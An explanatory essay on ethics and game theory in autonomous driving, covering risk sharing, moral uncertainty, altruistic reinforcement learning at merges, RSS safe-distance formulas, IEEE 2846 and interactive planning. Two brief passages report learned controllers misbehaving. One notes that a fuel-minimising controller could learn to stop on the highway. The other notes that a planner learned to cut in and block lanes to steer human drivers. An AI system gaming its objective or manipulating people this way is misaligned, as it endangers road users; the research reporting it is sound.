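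For now, a published ranking of duties helps people discuss what a car should do, but it is a poor substitute for testing the car's behaviour. If a car pulled out around a van blocking its lane, an auditor would need the exact conditions of the exception that allowed the manoeuvre, any tolerances in physical units, and a log of the car's estimates at that moment. If the log shows that the car classified the van as stationary and the road as clear for 110 metres, an investigator can check both estimates against the camera footage.

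## Weighing other people's safety and time

A specification can make avoiding collisions the top priority and still leave open whose safety matters most. For example, passing a stopped van puts several people at risk. If the car stays close to the van, it has less room to avoid someone who steps out from behind the van. If it swings wide, it leaves less room for an oncoming cyclist. Braking hard for either of them may hurt the passenger. The car can't remove all of these risks, so its policy for passing vans also affects how risk is divided among these people.

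### From crash dilemmas to small risks

Like Roff, the transport researcher Noah Goodall wanted to move the debate away from crash dilemmas, in which a car has to choose whom to hit. He argued in 2016 that designers should instead think about managing risk, meaning the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. A car shifts risk between people whenever it chooses a speed, a following distance or a position in its lane, even when the drive ends without incident.

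In 2018, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich made a related argument about mundane situations, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing with a poor view or turning across oncoming traffic. These choices seem minor on any one drive, but every car in a fleet makes them the same way. If a fleet passes ten million vans a year, a lane position that shifts a one-in-a-million risk of serious injury from pedestrians to cyclists on each pass would shift about ten serious injuries a year. Himmelreich also objected that crash dilemmas are about what one person should do, whereas a fleet needs a policy that people with different moral views can live under.

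Geoff Keeling replied in 2020 that dilemmas are still useful for testing principles, even if cars never face them. One such principle is that a car should always minimise total expected harm. In an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, a car following this principle that must hit one of two motorcyclists would hit the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. The principle therefore penalises people for protecting themselves. It would do the same in ordinary driving, where the car would pass closer to cyclists in helmets. Goodall and Himmelreich are right that most of the moral choices occur in ordinary driving, but extreme cases can still expose a bad rule for making them, as Keeling argues.

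### Surveys and official rules

The best-known survey of opinion on crash dilemmas is the Moral Machine, an online game in which visitors chose whom an automated car should spare. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported results from about 40 million decisions made in 233 countries and territories. Participants tended to spare people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old, although the strength of these preferences varied by region.

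The players were volunteers, so they don't represent any country's population. The game also made them choose between two groups. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray later added the option of treating the people equally, most participants chose it.

An ethics commission appointed by the German government had already rejected the preference for the young. Its 20 rules, published in 2017, put human life above animals and property but forbid choosing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. They also forbid offsetting victims against one another, but allow general programming that reduces the number of injuries. Under the rules, those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who aren't involved. In the van example, this principle would protect a pedestrian on the pavement.

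### A planner that shares risk

Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp, of the Technical University of Munich, published a path planner in 2023 that takes the distribution of risk into account. It involves no reinforcement learning. The planner generates candidate paths, estimates the risk that each path poses to each person, and chooses the path with the lowest cost. The risk to person $i$ is

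$$R_i = p_i H_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of a collision and $H_i$ is the expected harm if it happens.

The planner combines five principles. It tries to reduce total risk, treat people equally, protect the worst off, take account of responsibility, and keep risk below an acceptable maximum. Simple versions of the first three costs are

$$J_{\text{total}} = \sum_i R_i \qquad J_{\text{equal}} = \sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j| \qquad J_{\text{worst}} = \max_i R_i$$

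The following made-up risks, in serious injuries per million passes, show how these costs can disagree at the van:

| Path | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Passenger | Total | Inequality | Worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the van | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Wide of the van | 1 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| In between, slowly | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| In between, quickly | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 4 |

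If the car minimises total risk, it goes wide, which leaves the cyclist with most of the danger. If it protects the worst-off person, it passes slowly. If it penalises unequal risk, it passes quickly, even though passing slowly is safer for all three people. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

A weighted sum can avoid that result. With equal weights on the three costs, the car chooses the slow pass, but tripling the weight on equality makes it choose the quick pass.

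The responsibility principle gives less weight to risks that other road users create. Without it, a reckless driver could force an automated car to move closer to someone who is behaving carefully. However, a child who runs out from behind a van also creates the danger, and few people would want the car to give less weight to the child's safety. Any path that exceeds the maximum acceptable risk ranks below one that doesn't, however well it scores otherwise.

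Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios and released the code. Simulations like these can show how a planner distributes the risks it estimates, but not whether those estimates are accurate on a real street, especially for people hidden behind a van.

### Acting when ethical theories disagree

A designer may remain unsure whether to minimise total risk, protect the worst off or forbid imposing certain risks at all, which philosophers call moral uncertainty. The designer can follow whichever theory seems most likely to be right, or assign each theory a probability, called a credence, and average the theories' scores for each action, weighted by these credences. Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman applied such ideas to reinforcement learning in 2021.

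The theories are hard to average because they have no common unit. Suppose the designer gives 50% credence to a benefit theory, which scores actions by the time they save, and 50% to a rights theory, which subtracts points for imposing risk on others.

| | Wait | Pass slowly | Pass quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit theory | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Rights theory | 0 | −1 | −10 |
| Average | 0 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
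| Average with rights scores multiplied by 10 | 0 | −3 | −47.5 |
| Average after dividing each theory's scores by their spread | 0 | 0.81 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the rights scores by 10 changes the best action from passing slowly to waiting, yet nothing in the theory determines which scale is right. Dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of spread, removes the effect of the scale. The car then passes slowly whether or not the rights scores were multiplied. Passing slowly is a reasonable compromise because it comes close to the best score under both theories, though a designer who followed only the more probable theory would never choose it.

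Ecoffet and Lehman's version, variance voting, measures the spread of a theory's scores over many situations, so the theory has more influence where its scores differ more. They also studied a method in which each theory uses up votes from a limited supply. They tested these methods in simple grid worlds based on trolley problems, which differ greatly from real traffic. Rescaling also has a weakness that would matter on the road, because the spread depends on which actions the designer lists. Adding an action that nobody would choose can change the decision between the others.

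Knoks and Slavkovik observe in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that reinforcement-learning researchers often treat moral good as one more goal for the reward function and overlook moral philosophy. Unlike good and bad, right and wrong don't come in degrees. A reward can easily express that a risk of 3 is better than a risk of 4, but it is less suited to expressing that a quick pass is wrong however much time it saves.

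The rights theory in the table may therefore lose something important when a designer turns it into scores. It may be better to treat its firmest prohibitions as limits and average the theories only over the actions they permit. This would also make decisions easier to explain. Knoks and Slavkovik note that agents trained on human feedback can't really justify a decision except by saying that it maximised the reward, and an injured cyclist would be unlikely to accept that explanation.

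### Putting a number on courtesy

Once every available path keeps people's risk within acceptable limits, the car still has to decide how much of its passengers' time to give up for others. Social value orientation, a measure from psychology, expresses this as an angle. A car with angle φ scores an action as

$$R = \cos(\varphi)\, r_{\text{own}} + \sin(\varphi)\, r_{\text{other}}$$

At 0° the car counts only its own reward, at 45° it weighs both equally, and at 90° it counts only the other driver's reward.

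Suppose letting a driver merge delays the car by 2 seconds and saves the other driver 5. Yielding scores −2 cos φ + 5 sin φ, which is positive when tan φ is greater than 0.4, so the car should yield if its angle φ is above about 22°.

The answer changes if yielding also delays drivers behind the car. If each of them loses 1 second and their losses count as part of the others' reward, the thresholds are:

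| Drivers delayed behind | Net gain to others | Car yields above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 seconds | 22° |
| 1 | 4 seconds | 27° |
| 2 | 3 seconds | 34° |
| 3 | 2 seconds | 45° |
| 4 | 1 second | 63° |
| 5 | 0 seconds | Never |

A car set to 45° minimises the total delay. A car set to a higher angle will sometimes increase it. For example, with four drivers behind it, a car set to 70° would yield to save one driver 5 seconds, even if this delayed everyone else by a total of 6 seconds.

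The table counts vehicles, which may carry very different numbers of people. A two-second delay takes up 80 seconds of passenger time on a bus with 40 passengers and none in an empty taxi.

This kind of courtesy has limits, as the blocked lane shows. If the car pulls out when an oncoming driver is 90 metres away, that driver loses about 2.5 seconds, including the time needed to regain speed. If the car waits for the driver to pass, it loses about 7 seconds. Based on time alone, the formula would make the car wait only if its angle were above 70°, so a car that valued everyone's time equally would pull out.

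A careful driver waits in this situation because the oncoming driver has priority, regardless of who would lose more time. Courtesy weights are more useful for choices the rules leave open, such as whether to make room for someone on a ramp. They are a poor way to handle safety, since a car at 0° would give no weight to an injury to the other driver.

Wilko Schwarting and colleagues (2019) used social value orientation mainly to understand human drivers. Their system estimates a driver's orientation, expressed as an angle, from how they drive. It then uses game theory to predict how the driver's vehicle and the automated one will respond to each other. They tested it on merges and on left turns across traffic, using simulations and recorded highway driving. Including the angle cut errors in the predicted paths of human drivers by 25%.

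This is good evidence that the angle helps describe how people drive, but the car's own angle is a separate choice. If the system estimates that a driver is selfish, that is a reason to expect less help from the driver, but not a reason to treat the driver's time as less important.

### Altruistic cars at a highway merge

In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) used the angle to train cars by reinforcement learning. In their simulator, four automated cars travel along a highway among 20 simulated human drivers while another vehicle tries to merge from a ramp. The automated cars share their observations by radio, but not their plans.

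In Toghi and colleagues' system, each automated car's reward covers its own driving, that of other automated cars, and that of humans. They call concern for other automated cars "cooperation" and concern for humans "sympathy." An angle parameter divides the altruistic part of the reward between the two, and the researchers set it to weight them equally. The reward gives more weight to the utility of nearby human drivers than to that of distant ones, and it includes a bonus for a successful merge.

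When a human drove the merging vehicle, most merges failed if the automated cars were selfish. Most also failed if the cars cooperated with one another but had no sympathy for humans. Having one sympathetic car wasn't enough either:

| Altruistic cars | Failed merges | Drives with a crash | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four | 74.4% | 74.5% | 268.5 metres |
| All four | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334.4 metres |

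In one successful run, a car slowed down and moved left to open a gap, while the other automated cars sped up. After the merge, the first car changed lanes again to pass slower traffic. The cars had learned to coordinate these movements without rules that specified each car's actions.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the design of the test. Toghi and colleagues chose starting positions in which no single car could make the merge possible. Vehicles can't stop in the simulator, so one that fails to merge hits a barrier at the end of the ramp. On a real road, some drivers who couldn't merge would stop and wait, so the selfish cars would cause more delay and fewer crashes than in the simulator.

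The merge bonus also had about ten times as much influence as the other parts of the reward, and a selfish car never received it. The experiment therefore shows mainly that cars can learn to help with a merge when they are rewarded for it. It is weaker evidence that a general concern for other drivers would lead cars to help in situations without a specific bonus, such as a blocked lane.

Toghi and colleagues also trained cars at a range of angles and found that an intermediate angle worked better than complete selfishness or complete altruism. They judged each angle by the average of its crash rate and its rate of failed merges. Because nearly every failed merge ended in a crash, this measure counts the same event twice. It also omits the delay to other drivers, so the angle that scored best may not be best for traffic as a whole.

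*Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021) compared selfish cars (0°) with altruistic cars (45°) over 3,000 test drives. Among selfish cars, the merging vehicle usually crashed after about 220 metres or got stuck on the ramp. Among altruistic cars, it typically travelled about 450 metres.

An angle of 45° means something different in that experiment than in the two-driver example, because the reward adds up the performance of every vehicle the car can observe. With ten other vehicles in range, the car's own performance is one of eleven equally weighted terms, so the car becomes more self-sacrificing as traffic gets heavier. Anyone regulating the angle would also have to specify whose rewards count and whether to add or average them.

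### Human drivers who differ from those in training

In *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) varied how the simulated humans drive. Conservative drivers leave a three-second gap to the vehicle ahead and consider the effect on others before changing lanes, while aggressive drivers leave half a second and ignore that effect. They tested four automated cars among 18 simulated human drivers at highway merges and exits.

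| Human drivers | Drives with a crash, all four cars altruistic | Drives with a crash, one car altruistic |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.2% | 24.1% |
| Moderate | 0.1% | 17.4% |
| Conservative | 0% | 2.3% |

Altruism made little difference among conservative drivers, who left room for the merging vehicle anyway. The automated cars didn't need to make room themselves, so they learned to speed up in that traffic. Among aggressive drivers, an automated car had to slow down and hold back the vehicles behind it.

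The very low crash rates also reflect a separate safety check, which replaces actions that would soon lead to a collision. Three earlier altruistic systems from the same group crashed in 3.1% to 21.3% of drives among aggressive human drivers. The new system differs from them in other ways, but Valiente and colleagues credit the check with preventing imminent collisions. This supports handling safety separately from courtesy, since a car trained to help other drivers can still misjudge a gap.

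The researchers then trained cars in one kind of traffic and tested them in another. Cars trained among conservative drivers did worst when they met aggressive ones. According to the researchers, these cars had learned to rely on humans to make room, which the aggressive drivers did not do. Training among moderate drivers, or a mixture of all three types, carried over better to unfamiliar traffic.

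This result suggests that a car may appear considerate in testing because the simulated humans do most of the adjusting. Testing the same policy among less helpful drivers would reveal the problem before release.

One limitation is that the simulated drivers follow simple formulas that the researchers did not fit to recordings of real people. The aggressive version treats braking at 12 m/s² (about 1.2 g) as acceptable, which is harder than most road cars can brake. Real drivers may also change their behaviour once they recognise an automated car, which the formulas do not account for.

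### When both cars want to yield

Altruism can cause problems when two cars are both trying to help. Geary and Gouk (2020), in *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards*, describe a car approaching a stopped vehicle, with another car in the lane it needs to enter. If one car goes first and the other makes room, the first earns 1 point and the other earns 0. If both go or both make room, the outcome is bad for both.

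Suppose each car gives a weight α to the other's reward and 1 − α to its own. A car goes if its α is below one half and yields if it is above. The cars conflict if both are selfish and go, or if both are generous and wait. If the weights are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, this happens in half of all pairings. In simulated lane changes, Geary and Gouk found conflicts in 13 of 25 combinations of weights when they used social value orientation.

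They propose a formula that includes both cars' weights:

$$r_i^* = \frac{(1-\alpha_i)\,r_i + \alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,r_j}{1-\alpha_i\alpha_j}$$

If one car has a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.8, both would yield under the simple version. Under this version, the car with the lower weight goes and the other lets it in. Conflicts fell to 9 of the 25 combinations.

Geary and Gouk treat all conflicts alike, although two cars may crash if both go but only lose time if both wait. In their basic game, the new formula never makes both cars wait, but both go in about 39% of pairings, up from 25% under the simple version. There are fewer conflicts overall, but more of the dangerous kind. The formula also assumes that each car knows how much weight the other gives to others' interests, which strangers on a road do not know. A right-of-way rule solves the same problem without requiring this knowledge.

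### Who pays for altruism

The most obvious drawback of yielding to merging drivers is that it delays passengers. If a taxi yields ten times on a trip and loses 2 seconds each time, its passenger arrives 20 seconds later and may not notice. Over a million such trips, passengers lose about 5,600 hours. If each merge saves the merging driver 5 seconds and delays nobody else, merging drivers gain about 13,900 hours.

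A taxi company has little commercial reason to make that trade, because its passengers are customers and the merging drivers usually aren't. It may also worry that people will exploit a car known for yielding, or that competitors will choose more selfish settings unless all companies have to use the same ones. Either concern could push companies towards lower angles than the public would choose.

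Drivers behind the car are also delayed, though they chose neither the car nor its settings. Toghi and colleagues consider this objection in the 2022 journal version of *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*. They found that both human-driven and automated vehicles travelled further on average when the automated cars were altruistic than when they were selfish. They add that the delay fades as it spreads back through traffic, because the gaps between vehicles can shrink and grow.

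However, an average can hide a loss to the driver directly behind, especially when it includes a merging vehicle that would otherwise have crashed. Some people would also lose repeatedly, such as commuters already on the highway who would slow down every morning to let in others from a busy ramp. Developers who want to claim that altruistic driving benefits everyone should report delays separately for passengers, merging drivers and the drivers behind.

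### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

In stop-and-go traffic, a car can sometimes help the drivers behind it without slowing its own driver much. Stop-and-go waves often start when one driver brakes slightly and each following driver brakes a little harder. A car that leaves some space and keeps a steadier speed can absorb part of the wave. Its driver misses only a short burst of acceleration that would have ended at the back of the next queue.

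In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium tested this idea with 100 vehicles on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Learned controllers adjusted the vehicles' speed during the morning rush while human drivers steered and supervised, so these were not automated driving systems in the full sense. The test is still a rare example of reinforcement learning affecting many cars in ordinary traffic.

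The researchers trained the controllers in simulations based on recorded trips along the same highway. The recorded vehicle at the front didn't react to the traffic behind it. That assumption causes serious problems at a blocked lane, but it is more reasonable here because drivers usually respond to the vehicle in front of them.

The reward favoured low fuel use, smooth driving and reasonable gaps. It included the fuel used by the human-driven vehicles behind, so that a controlled car couldn't save fuel by making them use more. This is a form of altruism, although it concerns fuel more directly than time. The controller did not need to observe the following vehicles on the road, because their fuel use had already been part of the reward during training.

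Minimizing fuel use alone would have been a dangerous goal because a stationary car uses very little fuel. The researchers found that too much emphasis on fuel could teach the controller to stop on the highway, so they set minimum and maximum gaps to the vehicle ahead to prevent this. The controllers also worked through the vehicles' existing adaptive cruise control, and the human drivers could take over at any time.

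Cameras along the highway tracked the surrounding traffic, and the researchers used a model to estimate each vehicle's fuel use. In 2025, team members at the University of California, Berkeley, reported a trend towards fuel savings of 15% to 20% around the controlled cars. Vehicles closer behind a controlled car tended to use less fuel, which is consistent with the controllers smoothing the waves.

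The result is encouraging but doesn't isolate the controllers' effect. Traffic near a controlled car may have differed from other traffic in ways that also affect fuel use, and the fuel figures are estimates. Even 100 cars were a small share of the vehicles on the highway. The larger gaps may also have encouraged other drivers to cut in, which would benefit them and could force someone behind to brake. A stronger test would switch the controllers on and off at random over many comparable mornings. It would measure both travel time and fuel, and report them separately for the controlled cars, the vehicles behind them and the drivers who cut in.

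## Deciding what to assume about other drivers

In the highway merge experiments, cars trained among helpful drivers did badly among aggressive ones. Assumptions about other drivers can matter as much as the reward function.

A small game at the blocked lane shows how much depends on that assumption. The car and the oncoming driver each choose to go or wait. If both go, each loses 100 points. If only one goes, that one scores 2 points and the other scores 0. If both wait, each loses 1 point.

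| Assumption about the other driver | Car's score for going | Car's score for waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes 30% of the time, whatever the car does | −28.6 | −0.7 | Wait |
| Does whatever is worst for the car | −100 | −1 | Wait |
| Watches the car, and yields if it starts | 2 | 0 | Go |
| Goes 3 times in 103, as in one of the game's equilibria | −0.97 | −0.97 | Either |

The score for going in the top row is 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 2. With a fixed chance like this, going is better than waiting only if the other driver goes fewer than 3 times in 103, or about 2.9% of the time. The car should therefore go if that chance is 2% and wait if it is 4%, but few prediction programs could reliably tell the two apart.

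### Guarding against the worst case

The most cautious method treats the other driver as an opponent trying to cause a crash. Engineers assume limits on how hard the other vehicle can accelerate, brake and turn. A program then works backwards from a collision to find every situation in which the opponent could force one, whatever the self-driving car did. As long as the car stays out of those situations and the limits are right, the other vehicle can't hit it. This method is called Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability, after the equation the program solves.

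On a two-way street, the car can't avoid those situations. An oncoming vehicle that accelerates sideways at 4 m/s² moves 2 metres across the road in one second. If both vehicles are travelling at 30 mph, the gap between them shrinks by 27 metres in that second, so almost every oncoming driver who passes the car could have swerved into it.

*Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game* (Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin, 2020) describes two further drawbacks of the method. It allows for only two opposing sides, so it has to treat everyone else on the road as a team working against the car. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of quantities tracked. With 50 possible values for each of two position coordinates, heading and speed, one vehicle has about 6 million possible states and a pair has about 39 trillion.

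A related method calculates every place the other vehicle could be over the next few seconds and requires the car to have an escape path that avoids them all. Matthias Althoff and colleagues shrink this area by excluding behaviour for which the other driver alone would be to blame, as *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) explains. The car can then drive normally, but the method guarantees only that it will not cause a collision in the next second or two, and other people may still cause one.

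### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Blame is also the basis of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which came from the driving-technology company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts with a car surrounded by other vehicles on a highway. Any of them could hit it, and the only way to rule that out is to leave the car parked. RSS instead requires only that the car never cause a crash and that it can compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes.

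RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. Drivers should not hit anyone from behind or cut in recklessly. They should treat right of way as something others give, take care where the view is limited, and avoid a crash whenever they can do so without causing another.

For the rule about hitting someone from behind, the smallest safe gap is

$$d = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

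Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear driver's response time. The formula allows for the rear car accelerating at up to $a$ during that time and then braking at only $b_{\min}$, while the front car brakes at up to $b_{\max}$. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives example values of 0.3 seconds for the rear car's response time, 2 m/s² for its acceleration during that time, 4 m/s² for its braking, and 8 m/s² for the front car's braking. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), the rear car covers 6.1 metres before it brakes and another 53.0 metres while stopping. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is 34.1 metres.

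When the gap becomes too small, RSS requires the rear car to make a "proper response". The car may do anything within its acceleration limit until the response time is over, and then it must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, by showing that no collision can happen between one safe moment and the next. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm the result for movement along the lane.

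But the proof holds only if the front car brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$. To cover every possibility, a designer could remove that limit, but the car would then have to treat every moving vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and the gap in the example would grow to 59.1 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to choose the values.

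RSS has a separate formula for two cars heading towards each other in one lane, as happens when the car pulls out round the van. The safe distance is the sum of the distances both cars need to stop, and the one on the wrong side has to brake harder. If each car takes a second to respond and may speed up at 2 m/s² in that time, the oncoming car, travelling at 30 mph and then braking at 3 m/s², needs 54 metres. The automated car, travelling at 5 m/s and then braking at 4 m/s², needs 12 metres.

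By this definition, the situation is not yet dangerous when the oncoming driver is 90 metres away, because the safe distance is 66 metres. But the gap shrinks below that after about 1.3 seconds, while the car is still on the wrong side of the road, and both vehicles then have to brake. To spend six seconds in the opposite lane without either having to brake, the car would need to start with a gap of about 176 metres, which is more than the nearly 140 metres that the careful driver described earlier wanted.

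The 66-metre figure also depends on the oncoming driver braking. If that driver is reading a text message, the car may stop in the opposite lane, as RSS requires, and still get hit. Under RSS, the driver who failed to respond is responsible, which may help in court but does not protect the passenger from injury.

One advantage of RSS for reinforcement learning is that it doesn't depend on how the car chooses its actions. Hasuo describes a design in which a complex controller, such as a learned policy, drives until it is about to break a safety condition. A simpler controller then takes over and carries out the proper response, so engineers don't have to prove anything about a neural network. They still need a separate rule for each kind of traffic situation, and Hasuo notes that there are a huge number of such situations. The rules also depend on correct measurements of speed and position,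 and the braking they require can be harsh.

### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

Drivers make similar assumptions without formulas. They don't expect the car ahead to stop dead or a pedestrian to leap sideways into the road, although both are possible. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, relies on the same idea but does not quantify "reasonably foreseeable" or "preventable", as *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) points out. The paper's method can count a situation as foreseeable even if it never appeared in the recorded driving data.

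The engineering association IEEE published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. In an overview of the draft, IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For a set of common situations, the standard specifies which aspects of other people's movement developers must assume a limit for. When one car follows another, developers must assume a limit on how hard the car in front may brake.

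In one of the situations, which is similar to the blocked lane, a car temporarily enters the path of an oncoming vehicle, for example during a legal pass. Developers must assume a maximum acceleration and a minimum braking rate for the oncoming driver. As in RSS, the car may count on some help from that driver.

The overview gives symbols for these limits but no values, and existing rules offer little guidance. IEEE cites two precedents. A German regulation lets developers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². The UN lane-keeping rule classifies braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, but that figure applies to the automated car's own braking. In the earlier RSS example, lowering the front car's assumed braking limit from 10 to 5 m/s² reduces the safe gap from 39.1 to 19.1 metres.

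Deciding what to assume about pedestrians is even harder. IEEE's review of published measurements lists an average of 1.5 m/s for people using crossings without signals, and a maximum of 4.6 m/s for people crossing elsewhere. Another source in the review gives a maximum of 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. Suppose someone appears from behind the van, 2 metres from the car's path. A car travelling at 5 m/s with a 0.3-second response and good brakes can stop in 0.9 seconds. That is soon enough if the person is moving at 1.5 m/s and takes 1.3 seconds to reach the car's path, but not if they are moving at 4.6 m/s and take 0.4 seconds.

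Researchers can take these limits from traffic recordings, as *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) did for four situations. Work on people hidden from view was still under way, which is a serious gap because a van can hide a person from a vehicle passing it. Data also can't determine how rare an event must be before a developer may ignore it. If a limit covers 999 oncoming drivers in 1,000, a fleet that meets ten million of them a year at blocked lanes will meet 10,000 who exceed it.

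IEEE has since published guidance on choosing the values and has completed an amendment to the standard. According to IEEE, the standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction and does not guarantee that a system is safe overall.

### Predictions that leave the car out

Many driving systems predict where everyone else will go, then look for a path that avoids them. The predictions may include probabilities, like the 30% in the game, but they stay the same whatever the car does.

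Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, studied what happens when a robot plans this way in a crowd. Once the robot's surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe and the robot stops. Trautman and Krause call this the freezing robot problem.

One cause is that predictions become less certain further into the future. If a planner's estimate of a pedestrian's sideways speed could be off by half a metre per second in either direction, after four seconds the pedestrian could be anywhere in a band 4 metres wide, and a few such bands cover a whole pavement.

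Better predictions narrow the bands but don't solve the problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an argument from earlier work that a robot can freeze even if it knows everyone's path exactly. People in a crowd leave few gaps as wide as a robot, but they make room when someone walks towards them. A planner that doesn't model this cooperation won't move the robot towards people and rely on them to make room.

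The same thing can happen at the van. If oncoming cars arrive every six seconds at 30 mph, they are 80 metres apart, but the car needs a 110-metre gap to pass without making anyone slow down. Even with perfect predictions, the car waits until the traffic thins out. A human driver would probably edge out a little, and sooner or later someone would slow down.

Contingency planning imitates some of this. The planner chooses an opening move that suits several possible responses and prepares a different continuation for each. In a simulated test of *MARC* (2023), a car began to pass a parked vehicle, returned to its lane when the oncoming driver seemed unlikely to yield, and passed later. The method can therefore produce sensible behaviour, but one simulated example isn't enough to tell how often it misjudges a driver.

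The game gives a rough idea of how accurately the car would have to identify drivers who will keep going. Suppose edging out lowers the score by 0.1 points and shows whether the other driver is one of the 30% who will keep going. The car then passes the 70% who yield and retreats from the others, for an average score of 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. Waiting scores −0.7. But if the car mistakes more than about 7% of the drivers who keep going for drivers who are yielding, the crashes outweigh the advantage and it should wait.

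### Reasoning about what others expect

Other drivers also predict what those around them will do, including the car. Level-k models, which come from behavioural economics, assume that people reason about one another only to a limited depth. A level-0 driver acts without considering how others will respond. A level-1 driver assumes everyone else is level 0, a level-2 driver assumes everyone else is level 1, and so on.

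Sankar and Han (2019), in *Adaptive Robust Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a version in which level-0 drivers treat other vehicles as stationary obstacles. These drivers count as aggressive because they go ahead as if everyone will give way. Level-1 drivers expect this and are cautious. In the game at the van, level-0 drivers go, level-1 drivers wait, level-2 drivers go because they expect the other driver to wait, and higher levels keep alternating. So reasoning at a higher level helps the car only if it knows the other driver's level.

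While driving, Sankar and Han's automated car estimates how aggressive other drivers are. It starts by assuming that they are all aggressive. Every half-second, it compares what each driver did with what a driver at each level of aggressiveness would have done, and raises the probability of the level that matches more closely. The car leaves a margin for errors in its predictions, and shrinks that margin as the probability that a driver is cautious rises.

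They tested this in a simulated lane change on a three-lane highway. They compared it with a car that left no margin and one that always left the full margin:

| Margin for error | Runs with a collision | Runs with a completed lane change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 78% |
| Adjusted to each driver | 2% | 93% |
| Always full | 1% | 75% |

The adaptive car kept nearly all the safety benefit of the full margin and completed many more lane changes, but it had twice as many collisions as the full-margin car. It gained 18 completed lane changes for each extra collision, so it is better only if a collision is no worse than 18 missed lane changes, which few people would accept on a real highway.

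Every human driver in the test was cautious, although the car didn't know this at the start. The test therefore favoured a method that reduces the car's margin around cautious drivers. It doesn't show what happens when an aggressive driver briefly behaves cautiously and the car reduces its margin too soon. Sankar and Han don't report how many runs they made, so the difference between 1% and 2% may be noise.

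### Equilibria, leaders and followers

Game theory is another way to predict both drivers at once. In a Nash equilibrium, neither driver could do better by changing only their own plan. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) surveys methods that use this idea for merges, roundabouts and junctions without signals.

The game at the van has three equilibria: the two stable arrangements described earlier, in which one goes and the other yields, and one in which both choose at random. For the random equilibrium to be stable, going and waiting must score the same. If the other driver goes with chance $q$, this means

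$$-100q + 2(1-q) = -(1-q)$$

which gives $q = 3/103$. Both drivers then wait in about 94% of encounters and crash in about 1 in 1,200. Each scores −0.97 on average, which is worse than simply letting the other go first. An equilibrium is stable, but it needn't be good for anyone.

Having several equilibria is also a practical problem. Iterative best response, a common way to find an equilibrium, starts with a guess about one driver's plan, finds the other's best reply, and repeats until neither plan changes. If the program starts by guessing that the oncoming driver will wait, it concludes that the car should go, and the opposite guess leads it to conclude that the car should wait. The program therefore assigns right of way based on the programmer's starting guess, which the oncoming driver may not share.

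Leader-follower planning, also called Stackelberg planning, removes the ambiguity by assuming that one driver acts first and the other responds. The car chooses its plan $u_C$ to maximise

$$R_C\big(u_C,\ u_D^*(u_C)\big), \qquad u_D^*(u_C) = \arg\max_{u_D} R_D(u_C, u_D)$$

Here $R_C$ and $R_D$ are the returns of the car and the other driver, and $u_D^*(u_C)$ is the driver's best response to the car's plan. At the van, the car goes because it calculates that the other driver will then stop.

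In *Planning for autonomous cars that leverage effects on human actions*, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues (2016) used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what human drivers want, then let the car plan around their likely responses. The car learned to merge in front of people to make them slow down, and to block two lanes so that a driver would move to a third. At a junction, it backed up slightly to encourage a person to go first. Nobody had programmed these behaviors, and a user study suggested that they changed how people drove.

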